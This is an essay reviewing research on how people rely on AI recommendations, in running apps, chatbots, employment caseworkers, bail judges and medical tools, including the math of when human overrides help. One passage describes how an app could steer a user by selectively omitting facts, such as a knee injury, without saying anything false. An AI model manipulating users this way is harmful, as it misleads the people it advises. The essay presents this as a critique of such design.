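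Miller objects that in these designs Bluster only pauses before stating an opinion. The user has to think first, but the help she then gets is still about only one answer.

Since different people benefit from different help, software could learn what to offer each of them. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a task much like the running app's, in which people chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For each choice the software could give no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help on request. It learned from the records of 142 earlier participants which kind of help earned the highest reward:

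$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\, d$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the person gets the present question right and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is 1 if she later answers a question on the same topic correctly without help. The designer sets $\lambda$, which determines how much the person's learning counts relative to her accuracy now. Like the weight on an injury, $\lambda$ is a value judgement that the user may never see.

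In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, software designed only to improve immediate accuracy led to better choices than always giving a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger experiment, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time with an AI that was right 73% of the time. The software achieved this mostly by withholding help when the AI was wrong. But the researchers had given it information about when the AI was wrong, which no real system can have. A news article from Harvard's engineering school describes this input as the AI's confidence. A real system would have to rely on confidence, which is sometimes high when the answer is wrong.

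Teaching people was harder. Software designed for learning did better than software designed for accuracy for only one group in the first experiment and for no group in the second.

The results for explanations alone are a problem for Koon's view. People low in need for cognition learned more when they always got an explanation without a recommendation than when they got both, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often. A typical explanation was "pilates supports flexibility goals", which makes the AI's recommendation easy to guess. Withholding the recommendation does little to protect a user if the evidence covers only one option, and she may even trust the conclusion more because she drew it herself.

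### Language models and personal decisions

These experiments all asked questions with right answers and used simple models or scripted advice. A language model can do more, such as argue for both options or refuse to choose between them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this flexibility makes reliance hard to measure. A user may accept a model's argument and still reject its recommendation, and a suggestion early in a conversation may influence her decisions much later.

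Kim and colleagues (2025), cited in *Show me the evidence* (2026), found that when a language model's answers listed sources, people over-relied on them less and were more confident in their own answers. The model still gave its conclusion, so the finding supports adding evidence more than it supports withholding the answer.

OpenAI has gone further for personal decisions. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that when a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT shouldn't give her an answer, but should ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons. The company calls this "guiding—not deciding" and said that new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would follow soon. Later the same month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that people were bringing "deeply personal decisions" to ChatGPT.

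In the first of these statements, OpenAI also praises ChatGPT's agent for booking doctor's appointments and planning birthday parties. OpenAI therefore wants ChatGPT to act on some requests and withhold even a recommendation on others, depending on how personal and consequential the decision is.

OpenAI's general rules for its models, called the Model Spec, define how the models should follow instructions and respect users' freedom, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. OpenAI says its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. It also says users and developers can override most of the Spec's guidelines.

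These aims can conflict. Suppose a woman has thought about her relationship for a year, has heard all the pros and cons, and asks ChatGPT for a blunt opinion. More questions would treat her as if she hadn't done the thinking, and respecting her freedom seems to favour answering. If she mentions that her boyfriend has hit her twice, telling her that she is in danger and where to get help would be much better than giving her a balanced list of pros and cons. OpenAI's rule makes most sense when the model knows little about the relationship and the answer depends on what she wants from it.

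### What it costs to withhold the answer

Thinking takes time. A 30-second wait is trivial before a decision about surgery, but it would add up to 20 minutes for someone who asks a chatbot forty things a day. Miller recommends evaluative AI only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person has time to explore and is accountable for the result. He accepts that recommendations may be better for making many decisions.

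Many users want an answer. Miller's audience overwhelmingly preferred Prudence, but people who like the idea of careful advice may not read it. More than a third of Kornowicz's participants with the buttons left some of the evidence unopened, even though better estimates earned them more money. A user who gets only questions from one chatbot can also ask another for an answer.

Withholding the answer also lets the designer steer users less visibly. The runner with the aching knee has a 27% risk of injury on programme A. If an injury sets her back 10 minutes, A scores 3.3. Programme B scores 3.5, assuming her knee and her experience affect only her risk on A, so B is slightly better for her. Now suppose the app recommends nothing and says nothing false, but mentions her five years of running and leaves out the knee. A then appears to carry an 11% risk and score 4.9, so she chooses it.

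The choice of questions can have the same effect, as when the shopping assistant asked only about features on which a sponsored product excelled. A runner who sees "We recommend A" at least knows which option the app favors and can ask why. If the app has already scored A highest, hiding that result removes a clue to how it selected the evidence. A designer could reduce the problem by showing the most important facts for and against every option and letting her see the app's conclusion after she has reached hers.

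## How closely people follow recommendations

If the app asks the runner for her own choice before showing its recommendation, the designer can also measure how much the advice changes her mind. In most experiments on reliance, the person answers a question, sees the advice and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. If the question has a right answer, the researcher can count how often people accept wrong advice, which is over-reliance, and how often they reject right advice, which is under-reliance.

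### Why agreement is not reliance

Suppose 100 runners each guess which of two training programmes injures fewer people like them. An app then names one of the two for each runner, and the runners guess again. The app is right for 80 of them.

| First guess | App's advice | Second guess | Runners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 |
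| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

In the end, 84 runners give the answer the app recommends. But 60 of them had given that answer before they saw the advice, so the advice changed only 24 runners' answers.

The simplest measure of over-reliance has the same problem. Of the 20 runners who got wrong advice, 16 (80%) finished with the wrong answer, but ten of those 16 had already made the mistake on their own. Raees and Papangelis report that ten of the 22 studies use this measure. Another ten count only the cases in which the advice contradicts the person's first answer. By that measure, 18 of the 30 runners (60%) who started out wrong and got right advice corrected their answer, and four of the ten (40%) who started out right and got wrong advice kept theirs.

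Even a high rate of accepting wrong advice doesn't prove that people rely on a system too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the reliance level as the chance that a person goes with the AI when it disagrees with her:

$$\gamma = \Pr\left[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,\right]$$

Here $y^{H}$ is her first answer, $y^{AI}$ is the advice and $a$ is her final answer. The app disagreed with 40 runners and 24 of them switched, so $\gamma$ is 60%. Guo and colleagues compare this rate with the one a perfectly rational person would choose with the same information. The app was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. If the runners can't tell which 30, they should switch every time, and 80 runners would then be right instead of 72. They rely on the app too little, even though 80% of the people it misinformed ended up wrong.

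If the screen contains enough information to show when the app is wrong, rational runners would switch in exactly the 30 cases where the app is right, and 90 would answer correctly. Among the real runners, 18 fewer do. Six of those 18 errors come from switching too seldom, because even if all 24 of the runners' switches were in the right cases, only 84 would answer correctly. The other 12 come from switching in the wrong cases. Telling runners to trust the app more, or to trust it less, would do little about those 12, because runners need a way to see when the app is likely to be wrong.

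This distinction can change what an experiment seems to show. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations made them rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

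Two further problems affect nearly all of these experiments. The first is that counting accepted and rejected advice misses some errors caused by automation bias, the tendency to lean too heavily on a machine. A runner makes an error of commission when she joins programme A because the app wrongly recommends it. She makes an error of omission when she ignores her sore knee because the app shows no warning. The count misses the error of omission because the app gave no advice to accept or reject.

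The other problem is that asking for a first answer may change how people behave. Buçinca and colleagues used it as one of their delaying designs to reduce over-reliance, so experiments that ask for a first answer may understate how readily people accept advice in ordinary use. The evidence is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues, whose data Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who made their own prediction first and those who saw the AI's straight away.

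### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured reliance on a chatbot in three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. In each trial, one person attempted one puzzle that had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

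Most participants could choose to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which was shown beside the puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short explanation. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid about half the participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

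| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Press reports give two figures from the paper for how often people accepted wrong answers, 80% and 73%. People followed 79.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers in the first experiment and 73.2% across all three experiments. Of all the trials where the chatbot was wrong, participants rejected its answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong in the remaining 7.1%.

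Both percentages exclude the trials in which people never opened the chatbot, which were almost half of the total. In the first experiment, participants accepted a wrong answer in about 42% of all trials in which the chatbot had one ready.

Shaw and Nave did not ask people for an answer before they could consult the chatbot, so their percentages include people who would have made the same mistake alone. There must have been many of them, because people with no chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Comparing the groups gives a better idea of the harm. Having a chatbot that was wrong lowered accuracy by 14 points. If the chatbot made no difference to people who didn't open it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points among those who did. On that assumption, roughly a third of the wrong answers that people accepted replaced a right answer they would have given alone.

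In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

Payment and feedback helped. Participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20%, and followed 92% of its right ones, up from 88%, so they became better at telling good advice from bad rather than warier of all advice. But even they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% without it. Since payment and feedback were introduced together, it's unclear which mattered more.

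Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", which makes it sound worse than it sometimes is. They accept that deferring to a more reliable system can be the best policy. Participants in their experiments had no reason to expect that the chatbot had been instructed to be wrong half the time, and those who had it did slightly better on average than those who didn't. The experiments show convincingly that many people miss plausible errors, but not how often this happens in everyday use, where the error rate is different and people ask about much more than puzzles. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw likewise describes the work as a clean demonstration of the effect and says it doesn't map AI use in the wild.

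### Advice about people's own lives

People also ask chatbots whether to change jobs or how to talk to a partner, and nobody can mark those answers right or wrong. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and reported what they had done.

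Of the people who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. In the control group, where the chatbot gave tips about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. The 16-point gap doesn't measure how much the advice changed people's behaviour, because the two groups got advice about different things.

Luettgau and colleagues gave the chatbot personal details and questionnaire answers for a random half of the people who discussed a problem. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but a chatbot that stores months of conversation has far more information about its user than this one had.

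People seemed to follow high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and more than 60% of the time. The researchers had a language model rate how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. People were somewhat less likely to act when their problem was very serious, but even then 62% said they had followed the advice. However, most participants raised fairly minor problems, and the researchers couldn't assign serious ones at random. The chatbot may also have given more careful advice to people with serious problems.

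Following the advice did not leave people better off than the control group, who chatted about a hobby. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Personalised advice led to better well-being at the follow-up than advice without personal details, but no better than the hobby conversation. People who said they had followed the advice reported larger gains than people who hadn't. This was also true in the control group, so perhaps people who are ready to change something both take advice and feel better.

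These results are based on what participants reported, and some may have forgotten what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A more basic problem is that nobody recorded what participants had planned to do before they got the advice. A woman who already planned to see her doctor would count as following the chatbot's advice if it suggested the visit and she went. However, people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that prior plans don't fully explain the results.

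Most of the advice people followed here was probably reasonable, so the high rates of following are not evidence of over-reliance either. Only about one message in a thousand was potentially harmful, and the researchers' software replaced any message it classified as harmful before a participant could see it. It is worrying, though, that participants didn't seem to become more careful when a mistake would have had worse consequences for them.

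### Caseworkers who ignored the advice

Employment offices provide an example of the opposite behaviour. In 2005 the Swiss government tested a prescriptive system in 21 of them. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner designed the trial and evaluated it in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (2009). Swiss caseworkers can send a jobseeker on a programme such as a language course, a computer course or job-search training. The system estimated how many months of stable employment each jobseeker would have over the next year after each type of programme, or after none for the time being. It suggested the option with the highest estimate, along with any others that were statistically just as good.

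In each office, the researchers gave a random half of the regular caseworkers access to these suggestions. The caseworkers could ignore them without penalty. The trial covered 35,390 jobseekers.

Seeing the system's suggestions did not make caseworkers more likely to choose the suggested options. Caseworkers with access assigned the top suggestion to 12% of their jobseekers. The researchers also calculated suggestions for the other caseworkers' clients, without showing them to anyone, and the match there was also 12%. When they counted any of the options that the system rated best, the match was 29% in both groups.

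Caseworkers with access opened the suggestions for only 37% of their jobseekers, and those in Geneva hardly ever opened them. Caseworkers who looked at the suggestions seem to have changed their decisions little. If they had followed the top suggestion for even half of the jobseekers whose predictions they opened, the overall match rate would have risen to about 26%. Laboratory experiments miss this kind of under-reliance because the researcher shows everyone the advice.

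Behncke and colleagues think the caseworkers either decided to ignore the system or were overconfident in their own experience. They had some reason to think the caseworkers were missing something, because earlier Swiss studies had found that caseworkers chose programmes no better than chance if the aim was to get people into work.

But many caseworkers had a different aim. When asked about their main goal for low-skilled clients, about 40% named improving the client's personal situation and 35% named long-term employment. Only 25% named getting people back to work quickly, which is the first priority under Swiss law. The system counted only months in work. A caseworker who rejected its suggestion and sent an isolated man on a course to get him out of the house may have been right by her own standard but wrong by the government's. The jobseeker's standard had no formal role, since he could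 lose benefits if he refused the course.

*Caseworkers Discretion and the Effectiveness of Welfare-to-Work Programs*, a later field experiment by Ketel, Bolhaar and van der Klaauw, also found that caseworkers differ substantially in how they assign programmes. Such differences make it hard for any single recommendation to suit every caseworker.

In a later trial in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers first estimated how long each new jobseeker would be out of work, then saw an algorithm's prediction in a random half of cases. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses the trial's data on 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers from 2013 and 2014. The algorithm did not recommend a programme or any other action, but officials hoped that caseworkers would give more help to people it predicted would be out of work for a long time.

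Caseworkers who saw the algorithm's prediction revised their estimates only a little more than those who didn't. Giving it little weight was sensible, even though it looks like under-reliance. The predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were out of work, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. Nobody had told the caseworkers how accurate the algorithm was.

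Their behaviour did change, but in the wrong direction. Jobseekers with a short predicted wait became more likely to get a second meeting within a month and found work faster, while those with a long predicted wait saw no such improvement.

Other systems had better results when they bypassed the caseworker. According to Arni and Körtner, algorithmic information improved outcomes in a 2019 trial by Belot and colleagues that gave advice directly to jobseekers. In the United States, a national system ranks unemployment claimants by their risk of using up their benefits and automatically refers those at highest risk to job-search services. In Kentucky, where officials assigned some claimants to the system at random, it shortened benefit claims by about 2.2 weeks, according to a study cited by Behncke and colleagues. Because the American system makes referrals instead of recommending them, its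 success doesn't show that caseworkers would have followed the same ranking as advice.

### What makes people follow or refuse

Chatbot users and Swiss caseworkers probably responded differently in part because the chatbot users wanted help. They opened the chatbot themselves or agreed to discuss a problem of their own. The caseworkers got advice they hadn't asked for about a job they already knew how to do. In Canada, caseworkers resisted a similar system because they feared losing their jobs to it, and the government dropped it before anyone used it.

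Trust also affects whether people use AI and follow its recommendations. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. In the second experiment, about a third of participants used the chatbot at most once. They trusted AI less than the others, and their accuracy hardly depended on whether the chatbot was right. But Raees and Papangelis point out that trust, which is an attitude, can differ from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, a person may have to use a system they distrust.

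People rely more on the system when a task is difficult, especially if they lack expertise. An experienced caseworker, unlike a new runner, can compare a recommendation with years of her own cases. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies tested people with no special knowledge of the task, so the evidence may overstate how readily professionals would defer to the system.

Raees and Papangelis also describe research in which people relied on AI less blindly when a right answer mattered more to them, for example when avoiding an unprofessional email to a boss rather than judging the mood of a tweet. This fits the effect of payment in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but Luettgau and colleagues found that higher stakes made no difference. Higher stakes may reduce blind reliance only when people have some way to check the advice. Someone can reread an email or redo a sum,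 but she can't easily verify that she ought to leave her job.

Time pressure seems to have reduced people's ability to correct a chatbot more than it increased their willingness to follow it. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These people opened the chatbot about as often as the others and followed its wrong answers at almost the same rate (72% compared with 75%), but they were worse at finding the right answer themselves. In the pooled data, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle in only 6% of the trials in which it gave them a wrong answer.

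Accountability can work in either direction. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the fear of a lawsuit makes a doctor follow a recommendation she would otherwise reject. Arni and Körtner think a different kind of blame explains what happened in Fribourg. If the algorithm predicts that a man will find work in 60 days and he is still looking after 120, his caseworker's supervisor may conclude that she didn't try. Without the prediction, she could have said that he was a hard case. She can protect herself by putting more effort into people who are expected to find work soon, because she has a chance of meeting those predictions.

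Arni and Körtner did not observe supervisors blaming anyone, so this remains an inference. They do have evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that caseworkers prefer easy clients. When caseworkers had no prediction, they did not hold more early meetings with the people they expected to find work quickly.

Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people often stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, a tendency they named "algorithm aversion". Feedback had a milder effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where participants learned at once when the chatbot had misled them but still followed most of its right answers. Such feedback is rare outside a laboratory. A Swiss caseworker usually finds out whether a client left for a job, but seldom whether the client kept it, so she gets little evidence about the system's mistakes or her own.

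## Whether the human's final say improves the result

A caseworker who rejects a system's suggestion sometimes prevents a mistake and sometimes makes one. Her final say improves the results only if she prevents more mistakes than she makes, and that becomes harder as the system gets better.

### The override calculation

Suppose a decision has two options, one right and one wrong, and the system recommends the right one with probability $p$. The user catches wrong advice with probability $c$ and rejects right advice with probability $w$. Together they choose correctly with probability

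$$p(1-w) + (1-p)c$$

Here $p(1-w)$ covers the right advice she accepts and $(1-p)c$ the wrong advice she rejects. The system alone would be right with probability $p$, so her say helps only if $(1-p)c$ is larger than $pw$, which means

$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table shows 100 decisions by a hypothetical user with each of four systems. She catches half of the wrong advice and rejects a tenth of the right advice, so her ratio $c/w$ is 5.

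| Decisions the system gets right alone | Mistakes she prevents | Mistakes she makes | Right decisions together | Ratio she needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 7 | 78 | 2.3 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 82 | 4 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | 86 | 9 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 88 | 19 |

The user's final say improves results with the two weaker systems and worsens them with the two stronger ones, compared with always accepting the system's advice. Her results still get better as the system improves.

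Someone who rejects advice at random is as likely to reject right advice as wrong advice. Her ratio is 1, so she makes the results worse with any system that is right more than half the time. Someone who ignores the advice and uses her own judgement helps only if she is more accurate than the system. But a user who is less accurate overall can still help if she overrules the system only for a good reason. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and she overrules it only when she knows a relevant fact it lacks. She does so in six of the ten cases where it is wrong and three of the 90 where it is right. Her ratio is then 18, and together they get 93 cases right.

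The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the required ratio is ten times lower. A pharmacist who questions a correct dose delays the patient by a few minutes for a phone call, while an overdose she misses could kill him. Her checks may be worthwhile even if they lower the share of correct decisions.

### What the experiments compare

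Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a system together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that when there are more than two options, the pair may settle on an answer that neither proposed at first. If the pair does better than the person alone, the advice helped her. To find out whether her final say improved the result, researchers also have to compare the pair with the system alone.

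*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 studies published between 2020 and 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Against that second baseline, the pairs tended to do worse on decisions and better on creating content. They also did better when the person was stronger than the AI and worse when the AI was stronger, as the override calculation would predict.

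The loss was still there with generative AI, although earlier studies had given some reason to think it might fade. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall loss or gain. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

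Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether giving a human the final say helped. AI agents also did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The benchmark is slightly unfair to the human-AI pairs because it uses the better of two measured averages, which is more likely to have been raised by chance. That probably explains only part of a loss this large. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause.

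*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) provides the numbers for the override calculation. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, first alone and then again after seeing the answer and sources from a system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
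|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |

CORA helped the physicians a great deal, but their final say made the results worse than CORA's own. They reached the right answer in 34% of the cases where CORA was wrong and missed it in 10% of the cases where CORA was right, a ratio of about 3.2. Because CORA was right 87.5% of the time, they needed a ratio of 7 to match its accuracy. If they had accepted every answer, they would have got 36 more questions right.

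The questions came from exams and the physicians had no patient to examine, so they were unlikely to have information that CORA lacked. But CORA ran on an open-weight model that a clinic could host itself. With the stronger GPT-5, it answered 93% of the questions in a larger pool correctly, which would raise the necessary ratio to about 13.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better at diagnosis with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors using AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

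People and an AI system can do better together than either does without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people placed stock orders after seeing suggestions from a language model, which had seen the output of a standard ordering algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the language model with the algorithm and people with the algorithm.

### Judges who overrule bail recommendations

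In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. It recommends release or detention, and a judge decides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined these decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city.

A judge may overrule the algorithm because she wants to release more people in general, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate to isolate how well she predicts. They also couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, they could estimate this from the defendants whom more lenient judges released.

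On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better if they had picked their overrides by flipping a coin.

The successful judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. Years of experience made no difference,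 but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1,900 hearings from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge either saw an algorithm's recommendation or didn't. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble.

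The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin recommendations were harsher than the judge's own decisions, so they combined a prediction with somebody's view of how much risk to tolerate. Angelova and colleagues removed that view by holding the release rate fixed. An algorithm can predict better than a judge and still give worse advice if its makers set the risk threshold badly. The Wisconsin trial also covered only one judge, who may have resembled the successful 10% of judges in Angelova and colleagues' study.

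*Man and machine*, a review of this literature (Dyevre, 2026), concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. When judges mostly keep to their own view, an algorithm does little to improve or worsen their decisions.

### Medical advice

In a Swedish breast-screening trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas, but the radiologists made the decisions. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both kinds of screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between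 screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this could be due to chance.

These are strong results for radiologists with AI, but no woman had her scan read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. The AI also decided how many radiologists looked at each scan, which goes beyond advising. That fits the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that dividing the work tends to go better.

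*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had an AI tool with clinicians who had none, across 39,849 visits to Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool, which ran on GPT-4o, checked clinicians' notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red light. Clinicians had to read a red warning, but the decision remained theirs. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

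In a later randomised trial in the same clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians reversed the comparison in the tool's favour, but either difference could be due to chance. Treatment failed so rarely that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Clinicians with the tool did record better diagnoses and treatment plans.

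The trial also suggests that clinicians rejected a lot of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified 72% of the time. That figure could be too high, because clinicians may have had reasons they didn't write down. The trial had no group of patients treated on the AI's advice alone, so it can't show whether the clinicians' refusals did more harm than good.

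In October 2026, Microsoft compared its MAI-DxO system with a group of generalist physicians, but it did not test the two working together. The system and the physicians worked separately through the same simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases and the physicians 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the system diagnosed 80.3% correctly and the physicians 46.8%.

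The physicians could use reference materials but worked alone, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that when a patient's file didn't contain the answer to a question, software could invent one. Still, the gap between the physicians and the system is very large. On the difficult cases, a physician with a veto would need a ratio of about 5 to improve on the system, and one who always preferred her own diagnosis would bring accuracy down to 36%. The study doesn't show how well physicians would do if they overruled the system only occasionally.

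Members of the public did much worse at assessing medical problems with a chatbot than the chatbot did alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name conditions that might explain the problem and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some talked to one of three chatbots first, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

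| Stage | A relevant condition came up |
|---|---|
| Chatbot reads the full description and answers alone | 94.9% of cases |
| Chatbot talks to a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the chatbot |
| Participant answers after talking to the chatbot | Under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot were more likely to name a relevant condition than people with one. The chatbots alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without one.

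Taking the final say away from participants would not have restored the chatbots' 94.9% score, which they got by reading complete descriptions written by doctors. Real patients don't have such descriptions. A chatbot acting on its own would still have had to rely on what participants told it, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important facts. Two people also described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

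A second loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them relevant, and participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among them. All three models are now old. A newer one might reduce the first loss by asking better questions, and the second by saying which condition was most likely.

### When a person adds something

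A person is most useful when she knows something the system doesn't. A Nairobi clinician called Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant with a heart defect whom she would have sent home on any other day. She credits the Penda tool with helping her, but it could only read her notes, and Njeri herself heard a whoosh when she listened to the child's chest.

Social workers showed the same advantage in an American trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of about five people decided which of 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random share of the reports, they could see a score for the risk that the child would end up in foster care within two years. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

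The teams' choices of which children to investigate did not always follow the scores. Their notes suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, they had more time to discuss recent changes. They could also consider whether a visit would help, while the score predicted only risk. The algorithm did not decide any cases alone in the trial, but Grimon and Mills estimate that it would have done worse than the teams did with its help.

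People might also help with unusual cases, since a system learns from past ones, but the evidence is mixed. Grimon and Mills found the largest gains in complicated cases, including those where the workers felt unsure. But in a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Confirmation bias*, people working with AI did no better than the AI alone on three tasks with cases unlike its training data, perhaps because a person may notice that a case is strange without knowing what to do about it.

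Even a skilled user adds little if she makes the same mistakes as the system. For example, a doctor who learned from the same outdated guideline as the software won't catch the errors the guideline causes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes this overlap in errors in its model of how well a human-AI pair can do.

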